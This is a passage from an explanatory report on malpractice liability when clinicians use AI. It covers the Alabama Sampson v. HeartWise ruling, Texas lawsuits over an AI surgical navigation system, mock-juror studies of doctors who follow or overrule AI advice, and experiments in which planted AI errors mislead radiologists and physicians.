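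The court's reasons for reviving the claim did not concern the quality of the care. It did not find the doctors negligent, or even that the evidence against them was strong enough for a jury. Mello and Guha report that the case could proceed on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right decision independently. The widow did allege something like this, but the court did not revive the claim for that reason.

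The fraud claim against HeartWise concerned the advertising on its website. Alicia Sampson had to show that the company made a false statement about an important fact, that her husband reasonably relied on it, and that harm resulted. In the trial court, HeartWise disputed only the reliance. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before deciding to go. She said that she did not know what Sampson's husband had read there, and that he would have gone on his sister's recommendation. The majority thought a jury could still find that the website had helped to persuade him. One justice dissented, noting that the husband had answered "sister" to the question on the clinic's form about how he had heard of it, and had not marked the box for the internet.

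The court did not consider whether the advertising was false or whether it caused the death. The fraud claim against the clinic concerned a sign and brochures in the waiting room, and it failed because nothing suggested that Sampson would have left if he had not seen them.

### Why the negligence claim against the company failed

The negligence claim against the developer failed "for multiple reasons", as the legal database Justia correctly says in its entry on the case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The court relied partly on the developer's licensing agreement. The company still faced the fraud claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives a common but incomplete account, writing that the developer was not held liable because the agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

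The agreement mattered because it required HeartWise to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the clinic kept final authority over patient care. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering data wrongly or putting inaccurate protocols into the software, but Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. She alleged that the defendants had misread the ECG and the ultrasound, missed the diagnosis and failed to send her husband to a cardiologist, and the court held that those tasks belonged to the doctors. If a HeartWise employee had mistyped a measurement and turned an abnormal result into a normal one, the agreement would probably not have protected the company.

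Her expert witnesses did not blame the software either. Jared Ellis, a family doctor, criticised HeartWise for calling its programme comprehensive, but never testified that the report should have flagged a problem on the tests the clinic performed. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, said HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties. It screened for diseased neck arteries and aneurysms of the abdominal aorta, which hardly ever occur at 29. "I'm criticizing Isaac Health for putting him through it," he said, and added that he was not criticising HeartWise.

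On appeal, the widow's lawyers argued that HeartWise had chosen an inadequate set of tests. That amounted to a claim of negligent design, which her complaint had not included and her experts had not testified about. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a properly prepared design claim could succeed.

The court's last reason came from Alabama's malpractice statute, which governs claims about medical care. Both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under the statute. Since the errors alleged in the complaint were errors of medical care, the court held that the company could not be at fault for them.

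### "Screening, not diagnosis" and "the physician decides"

HeartWise argued in part that its programme was for screening, not diagnosis. Screening looks for warning signs in people who may be healthy, and further tests establish what, if anything, is wrong. If a product is not meant to diagnose, a missed diagnosis does not show that it failed. Both of the widow's experts agreed that this was a screening programme, which made the defence hard to rebut.

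The company also argued that doctors are responsible because they interpret the results and decide on treatment. This resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, although the court did not rely on that doctrine. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. But somebody still has to read an X-ray, whereas HeartWise's report already had the word "normal" on it. By Saylor's account, nobody had read the image itself. The argument worked anyway because it concerns whose job the interpretation was, so a company can use it even when no doctor reviewed the results.

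The screening defence is less useful against a claim about advertising, because a company that insists to a court that its product does not diagnose looks worse if its advertising suggested otherwise. HeartWise's brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. Ellis testified that the family may have thought the tests completely ruled out what they were worried about. The court said such criticism perhaps concerned the fraud claim but did not help the negligence claim.

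OpenAI has responded in a similar way to a lawsuit, though it can't say that a doctor made the final decision, because no clinician was involved. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. The plaintiff, a pastor, alleges that he relied on ChatGPT's guidance and delayed seeking care. A spokesperson quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) replied that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for diagnosis or treatment.

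### What the case can show about AI

HeartWise's software applied protocols developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota. According to the complaint, the company advertised algorithms drawing on decades of test data, but the opinion does not describe a model that learned from data. An expert who thought one of the protocols was wrong could have compared it with the medical literature and told the jury the correct range. A neural network has no list of ranges to check, so the design claim that was missing from this case would probably be harder to prove against modern AI.

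Other parts of the court's reasoning might help a patient who sues over AI. The court noted that HeartWise had not received the ultrasound images, and so could not have diagnosed Sampson's heart. If an AI tool reads the images, a patient could argue that a misread scan is the product's error. The company could reply, as HeartWise did, that misreading a scan is an error of medical care and that the company is not a healthcare provider. *Sampson* does not show which argument would win, and other states' courts do not have to follow it.

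The case is only a partial example of the double bind. The clinic accepted a reassuring result and the patient died, but nobody overrode the software, so the case does not show how blame falls when someone does. The doctors were also not liability sinks in Lawton and colleagues' sense, because they had real control. Nixon and Saylor owned the clinic, had chosen to offer the programme, and could have looked at the film or ordered a full heart ultrasound. Salloum could also tell from general medical knowledge that the programme did not suit a 29-year-old, whereas a doctor using an AI model often has no such clue.

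A trial of the negligence claim would have had to consider what competent family doctors do with a report like this one. The answer may depend on which standard of care the court applies. Mello contrasts the older standard, based on what practitioners customarily do, with the one in the 2024 *Restatement* of medical malpractice law, an influential summary that does not bind courts. Under the *Restatement*, doctors must provide the care that the profession regards as competent, and they are not excused because many others give equally deficient care. If most clinics came to accept an AI's "normal" without looking at the scan, following that practice would be a good defence under the older standard but a weak one under the newer.

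The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court in Marshall County. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported since, so it is unclear whether a jury ever considered what the doctors should have done.

### Other decided and pending cases

Mello and Guha's review puts *Sampson* among the cases in which clinicians consulted software before making a decision. A second group involves software that manages care or resources, such as the drug-management program in *Lowe v. Cerner*. A third involves software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, for example, someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The defendants were physicians, a technician and a clinic.

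Courts have treated developers inconsistently. In one case outside medicine, the court dismissed a design claim on the grounds that algorithms are not products and that liability might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Other courts have let negligence claims against software developers go ahead. Mello and Guha expect a developer's liability to depend on its contracts and on the state where the patient sues. In their journal article on the same review, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they call the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

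Two lawsuits in Texas involve a surgeon who was using AI during operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes them as still in progress in February 2026. Both concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent announced in 2021 that the system's software would use machine learning. The surgeon, Marc Dean, performed sinus surgery on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Each woman alleges that her operation damaged a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and caused a stroke.

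Ralph's lawyer told a judge that, according to Dean's records, he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Ralph argues that the system misled the surgeon, whereas the plaintiff's expert in *Sampson* blamed the clinic and excused the software. Fernihough's suit also makes specific allegations about the product, which the Alabama case lacked. It claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that Dean had warned the company of unresolved problems. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024.

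Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Before the company added AI to the system, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same incident, and they do not establish a cause. Nor can anyone tell whether the rate of problems rose without knowing how many operations used the system in each period.

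Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but HLC concludes that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. For software that advises a clinician, HLC's view fits the record better, because *Sampson* left the main questions open and neither Texas case had been decided as of February 2026.

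### Why there are so few judgments

Mello points out that most harm from negligent care never leads to any claim. Software adds a further difficulty because hospitals do not usually tell patients about decision support, so a patient may not know a program was involved. The Sampsons knew because they had gone to the clinic for the HeartWise programme. A patient whose sepsis alert never went off would probably learn of it only by obtaining the records.

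Lawyers also have reason to decline these cases. HLC notes that developers, data suppliers, hospitals and clinicians may all have contributed to one decision, so the cause of an injury is hard to isolate. Mello points out that even when the software clearly made a mistake, it can be hard to prove that the mistake caused the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors working alone find 80 of every 100 tumours, and doctors using an AI tool find 90. A patient whose tumour the tool missed cannot assume that a doctor working alone would have found it. The lawyer would need expensive experts to argue the point, with a real chance of losing.

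When a claim does go ahead, the two sides can settle: the defendant pays and the plaintiff drops the case. The court then writes no opinion on who was at fault, and the parties often agree to keep the terms secret. A developer whose product is in hundreds of hospitals has a particular reason to settle, because a judgment against it would help other patients to sue. Defendants also have most to gain from settling the claims they expect to lose. Weak claims may therefore be overrepresented in published decisions, and plaintiffs may do better overall than they do in those decisions.

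Even a trial may add little to the law, because juries usually give verdicts without reasons and the judgments that guide later courts come mainly from appeals. *Sampson* led to an appeal judgment because the trial judge ended the whole case before a jury could hear it. Evidence can also stay hidden, as in both Texas cases, where court orders prevented Reuters from seeing important material, including the surgeon's records.

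Appeals are also slow. The Alabama decision came more than seven years after Joshua Sampson's death, and it only determined which claims could continue. At that pace, a dispute over a tool that injured a patient in 2026 would reach the same stage in 2033 or 2034, when hospitals may no longer use the tool.

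## Two mock trials: a chemotherapy dose and a missed brain bleed

Few juries have ruled on a clinician who followed or overruled AI, so researchers have asked potential jurors to judge invented cases. In one set of experiments, a cancer doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. In another, a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a scan. Participants in both judged doctors most harshly when they had overruled an AI that turned out to be right, though how much more harshly varied a good deal.

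### A prediction from malpractice law

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted in the medical journal *JAMA* how American law would treat doctors who use AI. There was almost no case law on the question, so they reasoned from ordinary malpractice rules. They considered eight scenarios that differed in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

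The patient is harmed in four of the eight scenarios, when the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. As Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the scholars concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. Doctors would therefore be liable in two of the harmful scenarios, one where they reject a correct recommendation of standard care and one where they follow an incorrect recommendation to depart from it. A doctor who gave standard care would not be liable, even if the AI had correctly recommended a better treatment.

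On this view, the safest use of AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for what the doctor would have done anyway. A doctor who uses it that way gains nothing from it in the cases where it could improve care. According to HealthExec, the scholars expected the law to change, with reliance on AI becoming a defence for departing from standard care well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

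### The chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on the American public. In March 2020, participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions, chosen at random. In every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant less liability.

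The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- **Follow the AI:** a doctor who accepts the AI's advice is safer, whatever the advice is.
- **Follow standard care:** a doctor who gives the usual treatment is safer, whatever the AI advised. This is how Price, Gerke and Cohen described current law.
- **Follow both:** each factor counts, so a doctor does best by accepting standard advice and worst by rejecting it.
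- **Discretion:** neither factor matters much, because people leave the choice to the doctor.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. All three original researchers were on the team, so this was not an independent replication. The team chose Germany because its courts don't use lay juries in malpractice cases. A judge usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor fell below the standard of care. The team therefore asked German physicians to imagine themselves as that expert, and added a sample of the German public for comparison.

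The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints the German physicians' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose the patient received | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
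| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| **Participants analysed** | | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. In the 2020 sample, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 with the AI's backing and 4.55 against its advice. Doctors who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.09 and 3.87. Following the AI's advice therefore raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68, with or without the AI's backing. Both factors mattered, as the follow-both model predicts, but the AI's advice had nearly twice the effect of standard care.

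Price, Gerke and Cohen were therefore right that departing from standard care counts against a doctor. But under their rule, a doctor should be liable for accepting non-standard advice and not for rejecting it, whereas participants rated the doctor who accepted it slightly higher. The scholars had expected AI to become a defence long before anyone was blamed for rejecting it, but these participants already treated it as a reason both to excuse doctors and to blame them.

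The effects were much smaller in the 2023 American sample. The AI's backing made a difference of 0.42 of a point, about a third of the earlier figure, and the standard dose made a difference of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, which is fair as far as the ranking of the effects goes. It is unclear why the effects shrank. Public attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, but the recruitment firm and question wording also differed.

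Both papers also report that participants judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally. The researchers had decided in advance to treat two ratings as equivalent if they could rule out a gap of more than half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. In the 2023 American sample that margin was about 0.8 of a point, wider than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, so "equivalent" means only that any difference was modest. In 2020 participants rated acceptance significantly higher than rejection, by 0.54 of a point, and the two ratings still counted as equivalent.

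The German physicians were more lenient than either public sample, and they rated acceptance of the AI's advice almost the same whether the dose was standard or not. Tacconelli and colleagues still place them under the follow-both model. That is debatable, because their ratings showed no statistically significant effect of standard care, and the follow-the-AI model seems to fit them at least as well. With only 248 physicians, all recruited through four university hospitals, the experiment can't determine which model fits better. The German public, by contrast, gave standard care somewhat more weight than the AI's advice.

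Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story. The exclusions were uneven, leaving 401 people in the group where the doctor accepted standard advice but only 284 in the group where the doctor rejected non-standard advice. Uneven exclusions can distort the results of a randomised experiment, but this is less of a concern here because the researchers found the same pattern when they included everyone.

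In these stories, the doctor either accepted AI advice that was wrong for the patient or rejected advice that was right, so the ratings compare only the two harmful cases of the double bind. Participants blamed doctors more for rejecting right advice. But no version had a human adviser, and people might be just as hard on a doctor who ignores a senior colleague's correct advice. Every version also included the AI, so the experiments cannot show whether having it made the doctor's legal position better or worse.

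### The missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues did include a case without AI in their *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist being sued by a patient over a missed brain bleed, and 682 about a missed lung cancer.

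Within each case, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In two, both the AI and the radiologist missed the abnormality, and in the other two, only the AI found it. In each pair, the researchers told one group how often the AI was wrong and told the other nothing about its accuracy. Participants then answered yes or no to one question, quoted by Xi and Shroff (2025) in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

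The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

| | Brain bleed | Brain bleed, error rate disclosed | Lung cancer | Lung cancer, error rate disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56.3% | – | 65.2% | – |
| **AI also missed it** | 50.0% | 34.0% | 63.5% | 56.4% |
| **AI caught it** | 72.9% | 48.8% | 78.7% | 73.1% |

More than half of the participants sided against the radiologist even without AI. Hindsight may be part of the reason, since they knew from the start that the scan showed a bleed or a tumour. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who has written on radiology lawsuits, as saying that jurors in real trials struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves.

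When participants had no information about error rates, the share siding against the radiologist rose by 16.6 percentage points if the AI had caught the bleed and by 13.5 points if it had caught the cancer. If the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by 6.3 points in the bleed case and 1.7 points in the cancer case, but neither fall was statistically significant. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that Bernstein calls the added blame for missing something the AI caught an "AI penalty".

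Radiologists sometimes miss bleeds that software catches. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans from an emergency radiology department, 176 of which showed a bleed. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of the programs flagged. A second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other eight. If a patient had sued over one of those eight, their lawyer could have cited the software's correct result, and the doctor could have replied that a second radiologist missed the bleed too.

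Radiologists also have reason to overrule such software. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and only 18.5% found the rate of false alarms acceptable. Half trusted the AI when its result matched their own reading, but only two of the 65 trusted it when the result differed.

### What the error rates mean

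When the AI had flagged the scan, Bernstein's team told participants that half of its flags were wrong (a false discovery rate of 50%). When it had cleared the scan, they told participants that 1% of its negative results were wrong (a false omission rate of 1%).

Suppose the AI checks 1,000 scans. It flags 100 and clears 900:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 flagged** | 50 | 50 | False discovery rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
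| **900 cleared** | 9 | 891 | False omission rate: 9 ÷ 900 = 1% |

This AI is right on 941 of the 1,000 scans and catches 50 of the 59 bleeds, so it does much better than a coin toss even though half of its flags are wrong.

Disclosing the error rates made participants much less likely to side against the radiologist in the bleed case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. When the AI had caught it, the share fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% recorded without AI. In the cancer case, the shares fell by only 7.1 and 5.6 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce differences that small, so the evidence that disclosure helps radiologists comes mainly from the bleed case. The researchers suggested, according to AuntMinnie, that participants may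 have seen the two conditions and their outcomes differently.

According to Brown University, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is "magic" and never makes mistakes, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn otherwise. A false omission rate of 1% gives the radiologist a good argument. In the example, the chance of a bleed falls from 5.9% (59 in 1,000) before the AI checks a scan to 1% after the AI clears it, so a radiologist who also sees nothing has reason to feel reassured.

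A false discovery rate of 50% is a weaker excuse for dismissing a flag than it sounds, because the flag is still informative: it raises the chance of a bleed from 5.9% to 50%. A patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the radiologist ignored a warning that meant a bleed was more than eight times as likely, just before another doctor gave a drug that makes bleeding worse. A careful negative reading of the scan by the radiologist would, however, bring the 50% back down.

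Both rates also depend on how common the disease is. Suppose another hospital uses the same AI, but only 10 of its 1,000 patients have a bleed. If the software catches the same proportion of bleeds and raises false alarms on the same proportion of healthy scans, it will flag about 8 patients correctly and 53 wrongly, a false discovery rate of about 86%. A court assessing how reliable a flag was for a particular radiologist would need the rate for patients like theirs, which may differ from the manufacturer's published figure. To provide that rate, hospitals would have to record whether the AI's results proved correct, as Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers recommend for other reasons.

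The experiment tested only one value of each rate. If only 5% of an AI's flags were wrong, disclosing that figure could well hurt a radiologist who had overruled the AI, so this defence will probably get weaker as the software improves.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's team returned to the bleed case in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, this time varying what the radiologist did. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes that there is no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make a bleed worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

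The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the single-reading version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-reading version, the radiologist looked at it first without the AI and then again with its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Among participants who read the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (about 75%) sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those who read the double-reading version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the share who sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved.

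The double reading may have persuaded participants that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion before rejecting the AI's, or they may simply have given credit for looking twice. The study can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read first without the AI was also the one who read twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not investigate the reasons. If a second look is enough, a hospital could have radiologists recheck only the scans on which they disagree with the AI, rather than read every scan before seeing the AI's result, as they would have to if the independent opinion matters.

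That would take more time, and it would prevent the AI from directing the radiologist's attention at the start. Other experiments address whether it would make readings more accurate. It could also create awkward evidence, because a radiologist who withdraws a correct finding to match the AI would leave a record of having been right the first time. The study did not test a case in which the AI misses the bleed.

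### The incentive to order another scan

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo follow-up tests that cause anxiety and discomfort, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. Ordering tests mainly to protect against a lawsuit is a form of defensive medicine.

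A simple calculation shows how a change in jurors' attitudes could affect testing. Suppose a radiologist sees no bleed but could order a further scan that would settle the question. Let *p* be the chance that there is a bleed, *C* the cost of the scan, *L* the doctor's loss if a jury finds against them, and *v* the share of jurors who would do so, used here as a rough stand-in for the chance of losing. Without the scan, the doctor's expected loss is *p* × *v* × *L*. Ordering the scan pays when its cost is lower than that:

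*C* < *p* × *v* × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*v* × *L*)

If the scan costs $500 and an adverse verdict costs the doctor $1 million, the thresholds are:

| Situation | *v* | Another scan pays if the chance of a bleed exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 1 in 1,126 |
| Radiologist overruled a correct AI flag | 72.9% | 1 in 1,458 |
| Same, with the 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 1 in 976 |

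The change from 56.3% to 72.9% lowers the threshold by 23%, whatever the values of *C* and *L*. A doctor who thinks only about liability would therefore order scans for some patients they would not have scanned without an AI flag on record.

The calculation assumes that every missed bleed harms the patient and leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the thresholds would be ten times as high, but still 23% apart. The calculation also assumes that the doctor pays for the scan, though the patient or an insurer usually does. If ordering the scan costs the doctor only $20 worth of time, the threshold after a flag drops to about 1 in 36,000, a far larger change than the AI penalty makes.

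A flag is also evidence of a bleed. Even after a careful negative reading, the chance of a bleed may be well above 1 in 1,000. If so, the doctor in this example would order the scan with or without the AI penalty. The penalty changes the decision only for patients whose chance of a bleed lies between the two thresholds. The formula also leaves out the harm from delay. If a patient with a suspected stroke has no bleed, the scan makes them wait longer for the drug that could protect the brain.

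### How doctors expect to protect themselves

Doctors can also limit their risk by being selective about when they consult AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Tinglong Dai and his colleagues, in which physicians use AI too much when they expect it to agree with them. In uncertain cases, where a second opinion would be most useful, consulting the AI exposes them to legal risk if they overrule it and something goes wrong. Price, Gerke and Cohen described a similar confirmatory use of AI, but they thought the danger came from departing from standard care, whereas in Dai's model it comes from overruling the AI.

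Interviews suggest that some doctors think this way, although they don't always have the same fear. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten American physicians about a hypothetical system that recommends prescriptions. Most said they would completely ignore its advice if it differed from what they would do, because following it might expose them to extra liability. Nine said they would look at the patient's information first and the AI's recommendation last, as a final check.

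The mock-juror experiments suggest that ignoring the AI's options can be risky, because participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice that later turned out to have been right. One of the ten physicians nevertheless thought using the AI was "pretty low stakes", since a doctor given three horrible options could ignore them and do something else, "no harm no foul". Another saw the risk and worried about how lawyers might use a record of each recommendation accepted or rejected.

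The physicians also described protections that predate AI. One said that following the hospital's guidelines shields a doctor from liability, and felt more comfortable prescribing a drug after talking to the patient's specialist or documenting a review of the specialist's notes. Another would also consult a specialist, but did not know how to document a decision about an AI recommendation. These habits could work well with AI if the hospital had a clear procedure for disagreements. Otherwise, they may add referrals and paperwork without improving the original decision. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risk and change their practice anyway, so a mistaken belief about juries can affect patients as much as a correct one.

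Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system. One family doctor imagined an AI flagging a patient as a suicide risk. In this scenario, the doctor talks to the patient and judges that there is no immediate danger, but the patient later dies by suicide. The family doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability. A psychiatrist described the opposite case, in which the doctor trusts the AI and the patient dies, and expected the psychiatrist to be at fault. The interviews took place in early 2022 and concerned hypothetical tools, so they show what doctors feared at the time, not how they behave when they use AI.

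Surgeons in a separate study seemed more settled about their responsibility, generally accepting that it finally rests with them even when they use AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports on the study, in which a team led by Sara Gerke, one of the scholars behind the 2019 prediction, held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so. If it does, following AI will conflict less with following standard care, and a doctor who overrules the AI will find it harder to defend the decision as normal practice.

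### What a short written case leaves out

All of these experiments measure how people judge a doctor after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor's overall risk of blame also depends on how likely the harm is. Tobia and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to accept bad advice. Suppose following the AI's advice halves a doctor's chance of being blamed if the patient is harmed, but the doctor has good reason to think the advice triples the chance of harm. Following it would then raise the overall risk of blame by half and be worse for the patient.

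The cases are also narrow. Both chemotherapy papers use the same story about one drug and one kind of cancer, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge differently if the stakes or the time pressure changed. The story omits how dangerous a fivefold dose would be, which a real jury would probably want to know first.

At a trial, each side would call a medical expert, and lawyers would question both. In the chemotherapy case, the patient's expert might say that no competent oncologist would give five times the usual dose on a computer's recommendation. In the bleed case, the patient's expert could stress that the flag made a bleed eight times as likely, and the radiologist's expert could respond that half of all flags are false. These experiments don't show which argument would win.

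Participants also decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. On a 12-person jury with the same split of views as participants in the bleed case, about seven jurors would start out against the radiologist if there was no AI, and about nine if the AI had caught the bleed. A starting majority of nine may well be much harder to reverse than one of seven, which would make the AI penalty larger in real trials than in the experiment. But a persuasive juror who understands error rates could reduce the penalty. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often a doctor would lose.

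Most malpractice cases never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that the results still matter because both sides negotiate a settlement with the likely verdict in mind. But lawyers predict that verdict from what they expect a jury to hear, including expert testimony, which these short written cases leave out.

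## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

A court that finds a clinician negligent for following wrong AI advice assumes that a careful colleague would have noticed the error. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors in the advice and counting how many clinicians catch them. In these experiments, clinicians often missed the errors, even when they had many years of experience or had been trained in AI. In other studies, clinicians rejected correct advice, so telling them to be more sceptical would not solve the problem.

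### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, who in 2023 asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

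| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half the images. A radiologist sued over such an image could argue that most equally experienced colleagues would have got it wrong too. Hindsight could still count against the radiologist, as it may have done in the mock trials.

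These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. People also follow bad advice from other people. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

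### Flawed advice from language models

A BI-RADS suggestion is a single category, whereas a language model's advice can include a fluent argument for its answer. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

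Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed recommendations. These averages include the unaltered cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each.

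Planted errors may be more or less convincing than the ones an AI actually makes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used the AI's own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half of them. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

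The difference was not statistically significant, but the second figure matters for any claim that AI misled a doctor, because a misleading case can mislead the doctor and the software separately. Many doctors who agree with a wrong AI would therefore have made the same mistake alone. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

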